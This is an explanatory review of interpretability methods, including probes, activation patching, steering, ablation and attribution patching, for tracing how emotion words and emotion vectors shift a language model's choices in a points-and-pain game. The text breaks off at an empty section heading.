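# Tracing how emotion words and emotion representations affect the decisions of language models

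## Emotion words, internal representations and decisions: the background

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. When a user asks the model to choose between options, its choice is the next piece of text it produces, such as a digit, letter or name. The wording of the request, including emotional wording, can shift that choice. A model that normally picks the option worth the most points may pick another if the user adds that this option causes pain. Researchers have also found patterns inside models that correspond to concepts such as desperation or calm, and they can change what a model does by strengthening or weakening those patterns.

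Mechanistic interpretability can be used to investigate how emotion words influence a model's choices. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field have one large advantage over those who study brains, because they can record every number a model computes on the way to an answer, change any of them, and run the same prompt again. It is harder to determine what a given recording or change proves, and most disagreements about emotion in language models are about this.

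### How a prompt becomes a choice

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces, and looks up a vector (a list of some thousands of numbers) for each one. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer turns the stream $h$ into a new stream in two additions:

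$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes weights that sum to 1 for that position and all earlier positions. It multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum as $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$, where $a_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position's vector separately.

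After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and rescales them to add up to one. The model then draws its next token from the resulting probabilities.

Of these operations, only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The lookup table works on one token at a time, the MLPs work on one position at a time, and the additions keep each stream in its own position. So if "pain" is at position 60 of a prompt that ends at position 90, it can influence the digit produced at position 90 only if attention carries information forward from it. This can take several steps. For example, a head in layer 5 might copy something from "pain" to the full stop that ends the sentence, an MLP might transform it there,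 and a head in layer 12 might move the result to position 90. Several layers may also have combined the word with its neighbours before a head copies it, so the information that moves may be closer to "option 3 is bad" than to "pain".

The final position is also the only one with access to the whole prompt, so *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for computation that depends on the full input. In a chat model, that position usually holds a formatting marker that opens the model's turn and has no emotional content of its own, so any trace of pain found there must have come from elsewhere.

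### A minimal decision and its neutral twin

Tracing is easiest when the choice comes down to a single token. A prompt might read: "Choose 2 or 3. You receive as many points as the number you choose. Your goal is to get the most points. If you choose 3, you will also receive a moment of pain. Answer with one digit." The game comes from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), which also allowed the choice of 1, an option that earns fewer points than 2 and has no advantage over it.

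A model's answer to the pain prompt is hard to interpret on its own. If the model answers 2, it may have misread the rules or simply favour the digit 2. Researchers therefore need to compare the answer with the one given to a neutral twin, a prompt that matches the original except for the feeling. There are two ways to build one. Keeling and colleagues left the penalty out altogether, and each of their nine models then chose 3 in all 50 runs, so the models could evidently play the game. However, deleting the sentence also shortens the prompt and removes any mention of a side effect for option 3. The alternative is to keep the sentence and replace the feeling with something bland, so that choosing 3 brings "a piece of paper" instead of "a moment of pain". This keeps the structure and nearly the same length, which matters later when researchers copy activations between the two runs position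 by position. No twin is perfectly neutral (a piece of paper might count as a small bonus), so careful work would use several.

The bare answer is a crude measure, since it has only two values and often does not change at all. Researchers therefore use the logit margin, the score of one answer token minus the score of the other:

$$m = \text{logit}(2) - \text{logit}(3)$$

A positive margin favours 2. Considering only these two answers, the probability of 2 is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) reports a mean margin of 1.25 for Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-it in this game, before any intervention. This gives odds of about 3.5 to 1 for 2, or a probability of 78%. If a change inside the model lowers the margin to 1.125, the most likely answer is still 2, but the margin shows the change. The effect of the emotional wording is the margin on the pain prompt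 minus the margin on its twin.

The same digit can exist as several tokens, with or without a space before it, and Bianco and Shiller pool these before subtracting to get the margin. The margin ignores every other token, so it could still look reasonable when an intervention makes the model produce incoherent text.

The margin has a further use, which follows from the additions in the residual stream. The final vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything that every head and MLP has added at that position, and the logits are (again apart from rescaling) a linear function of this sum. The margin therefore splits into one term per component:

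$$m \approx \sum_{c} o_c \cdot (u_2 - u_3)$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds at the final position, and $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the columns of the output matrix for the two digits. One head might raise the margin by 0.3 and another might lower it by 0.1. The sum includes only direct contributions, so a head that copies "pain" to a middle position for other heads to use gets a score of zero, even if the whole effect depends on it.

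### The word, the implied emotion and the vector

This research uses "emotion" to mean several things, including emotion tokens and implied emotions. An emotion token is a word or word piece in the text that names or describes an emotion or feeling, such as "pain" or "desperate". An implied emotion is one that the text suggests without naming it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) includes a test prompt in which a user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. Most readers would think of desperation, though the word never appears. Text can also contain the letters of an emotion word without suggesting the emotion. "Pain au chocolat" is the name of a pastry, and "the injection causes no pain" uses the word to say that pain is absent.

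An emotion vector belongs to the model and not to the text. It is a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that a model computes as it runs) that corresponds to an emotion concept. The usual way to find one is to average and subtract:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}$$

The first term is the mean activation over texts that express emotion $e$, and the second is the mean over texts that express a range of emotions. Subtracting removes what the texts have in common, such as being stories in English, and leaves what sets this emotion apart. The projection $h \cdot v_e$ then measures how far a new activation $h$ points in that direction. Sofroniew and colleagues computed such vectors for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They labeled a vector "desperate", for example, because of the texts they averaged to compute it, and experiments have to test whether the label fits.

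Two scales from psychology, valence and arousal, help describe emotions in both text and vectors. Valence is how positive (as in joy) or negative (as in grief) an emotion is. Arousal is how intense or activated it is, and is high in outrage and low in nostalgia. The scales vary independently. For example, "calm" and "excited" are both pleasant but far apart in arousal. An experiment that compares only pain with pleasure varies valence, so it cannot show whether a more specific emotion matters.

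Psychologists who study judgement also separate emotions by their source. An integral emotion comes from the option being judged, like the pain attached to choosing 3. An incidental emotion comes from something else, as when a user mentions that her dog died this morning and then asks the model to play the points game. With an integral emotion, the model has to bind the pain to option 3, and a head somewhere on the route must carry that pairing, because "pain" alone gives no reason to prefer either digit. An incidental emotion isn't tied to either option, so if it shifts the margin, it probably does so more generally, perhaps by making the model more cautious or less attentive to points. Researchers should therefore expect to find its effect in different parts of the model.

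### Present, used, and decisive

A claim that emotion "plays a role" in a model's decision can mean at least three things. The first is that information about the emotion is present, so someone could tell from the activations whether the prompt mentioned pain. The second is that the model uses this information, so later computations would change if it were missing. The third is that this use changes the decision by moving the margin or, in the stronger version, flipping the answer. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. A model could use the word "pain" to prepare a sympathetic remark and still choose the same digit. Or, because of the pain, one head could push towards 2 and another could push equally hard against it, so that both use the information but the margin does not change.

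The standard tool for showing that a model's activations contain some information is the probe, a simple classifier or projection that reads the activations without changing them. A researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each "pain" or "pleasure", and fits a weight vector $w$ so that $w \cdot h$ is high when the activation $h$ has one label and low when it has the other. Bianco and Shiller's probes separated the two labels perfectly at the final token position from the first layers onward.

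This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompts contain the word "pain" or "pleasure" and a single layer of attention is enough to carry some trace of that word to the end of the prompt. In Bianco and Shiller's game, pain always goes with option 3 and pleasure with option 2, so a probe could also succeed by detecting which digit the extra clause mentions. They also scored the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. For comparison, they fitted a classifier to word counts alone, which scored 0.741 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That score is puzzling, since a count of the word "pain" should sort the prompts without error. It is also an inversion of a raw score of 0.259, which is worse than chance. It therefore seems unwise to rely much on the gap between 0.741 and 1. Bianco and Shiller themselves treat the probe results only as evidence that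 the information is accessible, and use interventions to test whether it affects the model's choices.

Better prompts would not remove the main limit of a probe, which is that fitting it does not test whether any later layer responds to the direction it finds. Researchers fit the probe from outside the model, using labels they chose. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example from a task that did not involve emotion. On trials where a model had answered wrongly, a probe on its final layer still recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate of chance.

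Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a probe matter, using one that separated true from false statements in the same Gemma model. They broke the model's activations into features, which are directions that a second network had learned. They then listed the features that line up best with the probe and the features to which the margin between "True" and "False" is most sensitive. The top 16 on each list had only 2 in common. Removing features that appear on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features moved the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The contrast is weaker on held-out statements (12.2% against 8.5%),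 so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but a probe's reading can clearly change a lot without changing the model's answer.

A probe's failure also proves little, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect, as Lin (2025) notes in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both mismatches in image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from positions in the final layer, though changing them no longer affected the prediction, while probes found little at positions in the middle layers where changes flipped the answer. In language models, part of this follows from the architecture, because only attention moves information between token positions. After the last attention layer, whatever a probe finds at the position of an earlier word such as "pain" cannot affect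 the next token.

None of the three claims implies that a model feels anything. Suppose a hospital spreadsheet has a column for reported pain and a formula that uses it to rank patients by urgency. The information is present, the formula uses it, and it affects who sees a doctor first, but nobody thinks the spreadsheet feels pain. A language model is far more complicated, and whether it could have experiences is a serious question, but this kind of evidence does not answer it. Researchers on the subject mostly agree. Keeling and colleagues did not intend their game as a litmus test for sentience, and Bianco and Shiller leave consciousness aside. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the Claude work for general readers, states that the findings do not show whether models feel.

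Researchers still disagree about how emotional wording changes a model's choice when it does. One view is that people in the training text avoid whatever comes with the word "pain", and the model has learned to continue such familiar wording in the same way, without needing a general concept of emotion. Another is that the decision is influenced by an abstract emotion representation, which becomes active whether the text names the emotion or only implies it. A third possibility is that many heads and MLPs each contribute a little to the shift in the margin between the options, and no single word-based pathway or vector accounts for much of it.

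## Testing causes by changing activations

The three views predict different results from changing part of a model's computation while it makes a choice. Removing one emotion vector should undo most of the shift in the margin if that vector carries the influence, but no single removal should undo much if many components each contribute a little. Recording activations cannot show which view is right, so researchers change them during a run and measure the margin again. They can copy in a state from a different run, add a vector, or remove one, and each operation supports different conclusions.

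### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching needs two prompts and three runs. Suppose a researcher has the pain prompt from the points game and its twin, which offers "a piece of paper". She runs the model on one of them, the source, and saves its activations. She then runs it on the other, the destination, and notes the margin. Finally she runs the destination prompt again, but at one chosen layer $l$ and token position $i$ she swaps in the saved vector:

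$$h^{\text{dest}}_{l,i} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{l,i}$$

All later layers then compute as usual from the altered state. The usual measure of the result is how far the patch moved the margin from its destination value towards its source value:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{dest}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{dest}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and a score of 1 means it moved the margin all the way. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the same formula with probabilities instead of margins. They take a score near 1 as a sign that the patched component is a sufficient mediator. A mediator is an internal variable through which an input affects an output.

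The researcher can patch in either direction. Putting the emotional state into the neutral run tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the shift when the rest of the prompt is neutral. Putting the neutral state into the emotional run tests whether the emotional state is necessary, because the shift should shrink if the model depended on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls these directions denoising and noising respectively, because the literature labels the prompt that shows the behaviour "clean" and the other one "corrupted". The labels fit emotion research badly because the neutral prompt is not a corrupted version of the emotional one, so it is clearer to say which state goes into which run.

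Restoring a component's activation and disrupting it can lead to different conclusions about the component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If both words are replaced by random ones, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. With the original words in place, disrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion.

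The neuron's saved value comes from a run in which both words were present, so it already includes the results of all upstream computation. The neuron is therefore not solely responsible for the shift. Patching the entire residual stream at the final position after the last layer would give a score of exactly 1 for any pair of prompts, because the model computes its logits from that vector alone. A high score shows that a state contains enough to produce the shift, but not that the model computed its decision there.

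### Finding a direction, then adding or removing it

Patching a whole vector copies everything that differs between the two prompts at that position. "Pain" is a feeling and "paper" is an object, and the two words also differ in spelling, in frequency and in the words that tend to follow them. To test the emotional part separately, researchers need a direction for it. The usual average-and-subtract method, known as a difference of means, works with any two sets of texts:

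$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h_n$$

Here $P$ is a set of emotional texts, $N$ is a set of comparison texts, and each $h$ is the activation at a fixed layer and a matching position. Dividing $v$ by its length makes it a unit vector.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used this method on sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. Sentiment is close to valence and much broader than a specific emotion such as desperation. Their texts were short film reviews built from a template, with adjectives such as "incredible" or "horrible". They also tried four other methods. One was a probe fitted by logistic regression, whose direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference of means (1 would mean identical directions).

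The choice of comparison texts probably matters more than the choice of method, since researchers who use different comparisons could test different things under the name "pain vector". Subtracting activations on texts about pleasure from activations on texts about pain gives mostly valence. Subtracting activations on texts about paper instead also leaves in whatever separates feelings from objects. Subtracting the average over many emotions, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, removes whatever emotions share.

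With a direction in hand, a researcher can patch only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h + (h_{\text{source}} \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Tigges and colleagues did this in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model. At the best layer, the difference-of-means direction shifted the margin between positive and negative answers by 74% on template reviews with new adjectives, but by only 27% on real film reviews. A random direction shifted it by less than half a percent on both. The difference-of-means direction clearly carries something the model uses, but on natural text the model seems to represent most of the difference between positive and negative reviews elsewhere, or in a form this direction misses. A direction they trained specifically to maximise the effect of the patch shifted the margin by 47% on the real reviews.

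Steering adds a multiple of the vector and needs no source run:

$$h \leftarrow h + \varepsilon v$$

For example, Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of an enthusiastic review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction to its activations. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed fairly coherent. Such steering can show that a change along $v$ is sufficient to move the output, but not that the model relies on $v$ without steering, partly because a large $\varepsilon$ can produce an off-distribution activation, which the model would not reach on ordinary text. A sensible unit for $\varepsilon$ is the gap in $h \cdot v$ that the emotional wording itself creates, because the effect of a change ten times that size is weak evidence about the effect of the wording. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control, since a large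 enough change in any direction may alter the model's choice.

Directional ablation does the opposite, and removes the part of the activation that lies along the unit vector:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The projection onto $v$ is then zero, and everything at right angles to $v$ is unchanged. This tests necessity. If the shift in the margin remains, the model did not need that direction at the places where the researcher removed it. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in a model classifying real film reviews, its above-chance accuracy fell by 76%. On a two-way choice, a model that had always been right would fall from 100% to 62%. Ablating the direction only at the commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. Commas have no sentiment, so the model must have stored the tone of the preceding words there and used it later. In the points game, a researcher who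 intervened only at the word "pain" in a middle layer could miss a copy that the model had already stored at the next full stop.

Ablation has a trap in its use of zero. Suppose neutral prompts project to 5 on some direction and pain prompts project to 7. Ablation takes away 7, though the wording contributed only 2, and the loss of the other 5 may disturb things that have nothing to do with pain. A safer version sets the projection to its average over neutral prompts:

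$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v + (\bar{h}_N \cdot v)\,v$$

Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing an activation with a mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero (zero ablation), since a zero activation has no special meaning. They generally recommend patching in activations from a paired prompt over either method. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, reserves zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair exists.

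### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching applies causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits an effect according to the route it takes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They explain it with the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug has both a direct effect and an indirect effect through aspirin. A trial that only compares treated with untreated patients measures the two together.

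In a prompt, the wording $w$ is the treatment, an internal signal $e$ is the possible mediator, and the margin $m$ is the outcome. Write $e_1$ for the value of the signal on the emotional prompt, $e_0$ for its value on the neutral one, and $m(w, e)$ for the margin given a wording and a signal. Then:

$$\text{total} = m(1, e_1) - m(0, e_0)$$
$$\text{direct} = m(1, e_0) - m(0, e_0)$$
$$\text{indirect} = m(0, e_1) - m(0, e_0)$$

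A researcher measures the direct effect by changing the word while holding the signal at its neutral value. They measure the indirect effect by keeping the neutral word and giving the signal the value it would have had with the emotional one. With a language model, they can run all four combinations of word and signal value on the same prompt.

An invented example shows how the operations fit together. No real model is this simple. Let $w = 1$ if the prompt contains "pain" and $w = 0$ if it contains a neutral word. The word produces an internal emotion signal $e = 2w$, and the margin in favour of the painless option is

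$$m = 0.5w + \min(e, 1)$$

Increasing the signal raises the margin only until the signal reaches 1. On the pain prompt, $e$ is 2 and the margin is $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$. On the neutral prompt, both are 0. The total effect is therefore 1.5, the direct effect is 0.5 and the indirect effect is 1. The table gives the margin after three interventions on $e$.

| Intervention | Pain run (1.5 before) | Neutral run (0 before) |
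|---|---|---|
| Set $e$ to 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set $e$ to 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add 1 to $e$ | 1.5 | 1 |

Setting $e$ to 0 in the pain run lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, so two-thirds of the shift depends on the signal. Patching from the neutral run and ablation would both make this same change, because $e$ is 0 in the neutral run. The margin is still positive, so the digit alone would not show the change. The remaining 0.5 is "direct" only in the sense that it reaches the margin without passing through $e$. It might come from a learned association with the word, or from a second emotion signal that nobody has found.

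Inserting $e = 2$ in the neutral run raises the margin from 0 to 1, although the prompt never mentions pain. The signal can therefore produce part of the shift without the word, but not all of it.

The last row is the most likely to mislead. Adding 1 to $e$ in the pain run does nothing, because the signal is already past the point where increasing it has an effect. Someone who steered only on pain prompts would report that the emotion signal has no influence, though removing it entirely lowers the margin by 1. Subtracting 1 would not reveal the influence either, since it leaves $e$ at 1 and the margin unchanged at 1.5. The slope of $m$ with respect to $e$ is zero in the pain run, so a gradient-based estimate would also miss the influence. In the neutral run, adding 1 raises the margin by 1, as much as inserting the full value of 2. A steering result therefore depends on the signal's starting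 value, and an experiment should include both prompts and several values of $\varepsilon$.

In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, and patching in either direction moves the margin by 1. Both facts depend on the plus sign in the formula. If the model needed the word and the signal together, so that $m = w \times \min(e, 1)$, the total effect would be 1, but the direct and indirect effects would both be 0 because neither route works alone. Setting $e$ to 0 in the pain run would remove the whole shift, while inserting the pain run's $e$ in the neutral run would change nothing. If either one were enough, so that $m = \max(w, \min(e, 1))$, inserting $e$ in the neutral run would produce the whole shift, but removing it from the pain run would change nothing because the word alone would still produce the shift. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as AND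 and OR gates. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss components in one of them.

Real models contain both cases. The OR case occurs when researchers disable an attention head and other heads take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the loss, leaving about 30% visible. An emotion component with a backup would therefore look less important than it normally is. Vig and colleagues, however, found that the direct and indirect effects in their experiments roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised them in such a non-linear system.

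The study examined gender bias in GPT-2. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The study then kept "nurse" in the text and set single neurons to the values they would take for "man", to measure how much of the change each neuron accounted for. In a related test with attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. This result may not carry over to emotion words, and the three views differ on whether their influence is as concentrated.

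### From random noise to matched prompts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the method widely known with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They added random noise to the token vectors of the subject's name, which usually made the model answer incorrectly, and then restored one internal state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

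Adding noise doesn't require a second prompt, but it may disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the question. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapping the key word for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". In one test, they patched the MLPs in GPT-2 XL. The peak that had seemed to show where the model recalls facts was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap.

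Another of their tests, on GPT-2 small, suggests a reason. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the right name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them then recovered only about half of the margin, whereas restoring the same heads after a word swap recovered all of it. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible, though they do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

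Studies from 2026 mostly follow this advice. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) examined what four open models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code it describes. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs that differ in one or two small places, such as "even" in one program and "odd" in another. They then patched activations in both directions, at every layer and at every position from the first difference onward.

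### Choosing the prompts and the places to patch

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. If the emotional clause is one token longer, every later position holds a different part of the sentence, and a patch will change more than the emotion. Models split words into tokens differently, so prompts of equal length in one model may differ in length in another. Abdelsalam and colleagues checked their changes against all four of their models. When lengths differ, the *reward-lens* library copies only along the shared length, but this does not make the positions correspond in meaning.

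Patching can only find components that respond to a difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation traces the language. Similarly, replacing "a moment of pain" with "a piece of paper" changes two words, so a patch will also pick up the difference between "moment" and "piece". Another pair keeps the pain in both prompts but attaches it to option 3 in one and option 2 in the other. Both prompts then contain the same emotion word, so a patch that shifts the margin must have changed which option the pain is attached to. This may be the most informative comparison for an integral emotion.

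The results can depend on which words the researcher changes. In the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three main name-copying heads when they changed only the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream at each layer and position first, then single heads and MLPs where that has an effect, and finally the paths between components. Across tasks, the position where patching the residual stream has an effect tends to move from the changed word in early layers to the final token in later ones. Abdelsalam and colleagues found that the effect at the changed word peaked around layer 2, with a median score of 1.01, and the effect at the final position peaked around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00. In between, around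 layers 10 and 11, a few other tokens had a median score of 0.52, though a typical run had only one such token. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found the same shift from the changed word to the final token.

High scores at the two ends of the sweep are not very informative. They are almost guaranteed, because the difference between the prompts has to start at the changed word and finish at the last position. Patches in the middle are more useful, since they can show which tokens hold the information on the way and when it leaves the word "pain". Even there, a patch to the residual stream copies everything that differs between the twin prompts, so the researcher needs a direction to test whether the emotional part is responsible.

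When patching single layers has almost no effect, researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect was then typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. This may be because the layers act jointly, or because the larger patch stops the original information from getting back in. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and attributing a joint result to the group as a whole.

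### Choosing the measure and the donor

Most researchers in this area prefer the logit margin to probability, because the same change in the margin can produce a large or negligible change in probability. Raising the margin from 0 to 2 takes the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes it from 98.2% to 99.8%. Probability can also hide the effect of components that work against an answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 3% before the patch, so a head that lowered it could do so by at most 3 percentage points, and its effect was detected only in the margin.

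The margin can also move towards the source when a patch only damages the model. Before the patch, the model usually favours the destination's answer strongly, so a patch that makes it less sure of everything will reduce that lead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest looking at the two logits separately. If the patch lowers the logit for 3 and leaves the logit for 2 unchanged, it may have weakened the old answer without strengthening the new one.

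The recovery score is also a problem because it divides by the total effect, which can be small. If the emotional wording moves the margin by only 0.04 and a patch moves it by 0.03, the score is 75%, even though an irrelevant patch might have done the same. Abdelsalam and colleagues repeated their analysis without the pairs whose margins differed by less than 0.1 logits. This check seems especially important for emotion, since adding a feeling to a prompt may change a choice much less than changing a fact does. Reporting the raw change next to the score would avoid most of the confusion.

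The last decision is where to get the replacement activation. Researchers call this source the donor. A matched donor is the twin of the same prompt, so nearly everything else in the activation stays the same, but the result may reflect a quirk of that pair. Averaging over many pain prompts or many neutral ones smooths out these quirks. But if the researcher replaces the whole vector with this class average, the prompt loses details it needs, such as the number of the option under discussion. Averages are safer when the researcher uses them to set only the projection onto one direction.

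Zhang and McCoy provide some evidence that a general difference can replace a matched donor. They fitted a formula that builds a sentence's activation from its words, each paired with its grammatical role, and used it to calculate the change that would turn the subject from "actor" into "linguist". Applying this change had almost the same effect as patching from a real run, with a correlation above 0.999 in three models. However, their sentences all had the same simple form, so the result may not hold for free text. The formula also represents the same word differently in different roles. If emotion words work this way, an average over prompts that attach pain to option 3 might fail when the pain is attached to option 2.

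A few additional runs make a patching result much more convincing, whatever the donor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on prompts not used in the search, and control patches that insert unrelated states. For the points game, a control might insert the activation from a prompt about the weather at the same layer and position. If this activation moves the margin as far as the pain state does, the effect comes from disturbing the model at that point rather than from anything specific to pain.

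## Attribution, and how to combine it with intervention

Activation patching needs a separate run for every site it tests. Google's Gemma-2-9B, whose chat version played the points game in Bianco and Shiller's study, has 42 layers, each with 16 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, so a 90-token prompt produces about 60,000 head activations and 54 million neuron activations. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the larger Chinchilla 70B. Attribution methods estimate the effect of patching at all of these sites from a few passes through the model, so researchers can use exact patching only on the sites that seem to matter.

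### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Let $a$ be the activation at some site in the destination run and $a'$ the activation at the same site in the source run. Exact patching measures $\Delta = m(a') - m(a)$, where $m$ is the resulting margin. For a small change, calculus gives an approximation:

$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ lists how fast the margin changes as each number in the activation changes. Attribution patching takes the last term as its estimate of the effect:

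$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train networks, computes this gradient for every site in one backward pass. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every site on a pair of prompts. The estimate is exact if the margin changes linearly between the two activations.

In the invented example from the previous section, the emotion signal $e$ adds $\min(e, 1)$ to the margin, so raising $e$ above 1 has no further effect. The table shows what attribution patching would estimate for the signal's effect from each starting point.

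| Starting run | Gradient there | Change in $e$ | Estimate | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain ($e = 2$) | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral ($e = 0$) | 1 | +2 | 2 | 1 |

From the pain run, the estimate misses the signal entirely. From the neutral run, it is twice the true effect.

Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, fixes this by averaging the gradient along the whole line between the two activations:

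$$\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a m\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\, dt$$

The fundamental theorem of calculus makes this an equality. In the example, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by a change of 2 gives 1, and multiplying it by a change of −2 gives −1, which are the true effects.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. The version that needs the least computation uses one gradient, taken at the midpoint. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that this estimate was closer to true patching than the usual starting-point estimate at most of the sites it compared. The midpoint estimate would not help in the invented example, where the midpoint falls exactly on the bend.

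The equality also holds only if the researcher moves one site at a time, which again requires a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Moving all the sites together needs less computation, but the scores mix each site's own effect with its interactions with the others.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important site. One is saturation, as in the pain run above. In a transformer it often happens in attention, because the softmax is almost flat when a head gives a position nearly all or nearly none of its weight. Suppose a head at the final position gives "paper" a weight of 0.001 in the neutral run, and that the word "pain" would raise the underlying score by 6.9, bringing the weight to 0.5. The gradient in the neutral run predicts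 a rise of only 0.007. The gradient in the pain run, where the softmax is steepest, predicts a change about 3.5 times too large. The choice of starting run matters a lot here, because a researcher would hope to find heads like this one, which give little weight to neutral words and much more to emotional ones.

The other is cancellation. Suppose a head raises the margin by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later components, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 11%, the estimate is almost zero.

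*AtP* addresses saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation after them. It addresses cancellation by repeating the backward pass, each time with the gradient through one layer set to zero, and averaging the sizes of the results. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. When Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching still found the important sites with less computation than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of sites.

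False alarms can be common, but they are a smaller problem because exact patching exposes them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between components and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. For the outliers the paper examined, the margin rose quickly at the start of the change and then levelled off, as it does from the neutral run in the invented example.

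### Correcting the estimates

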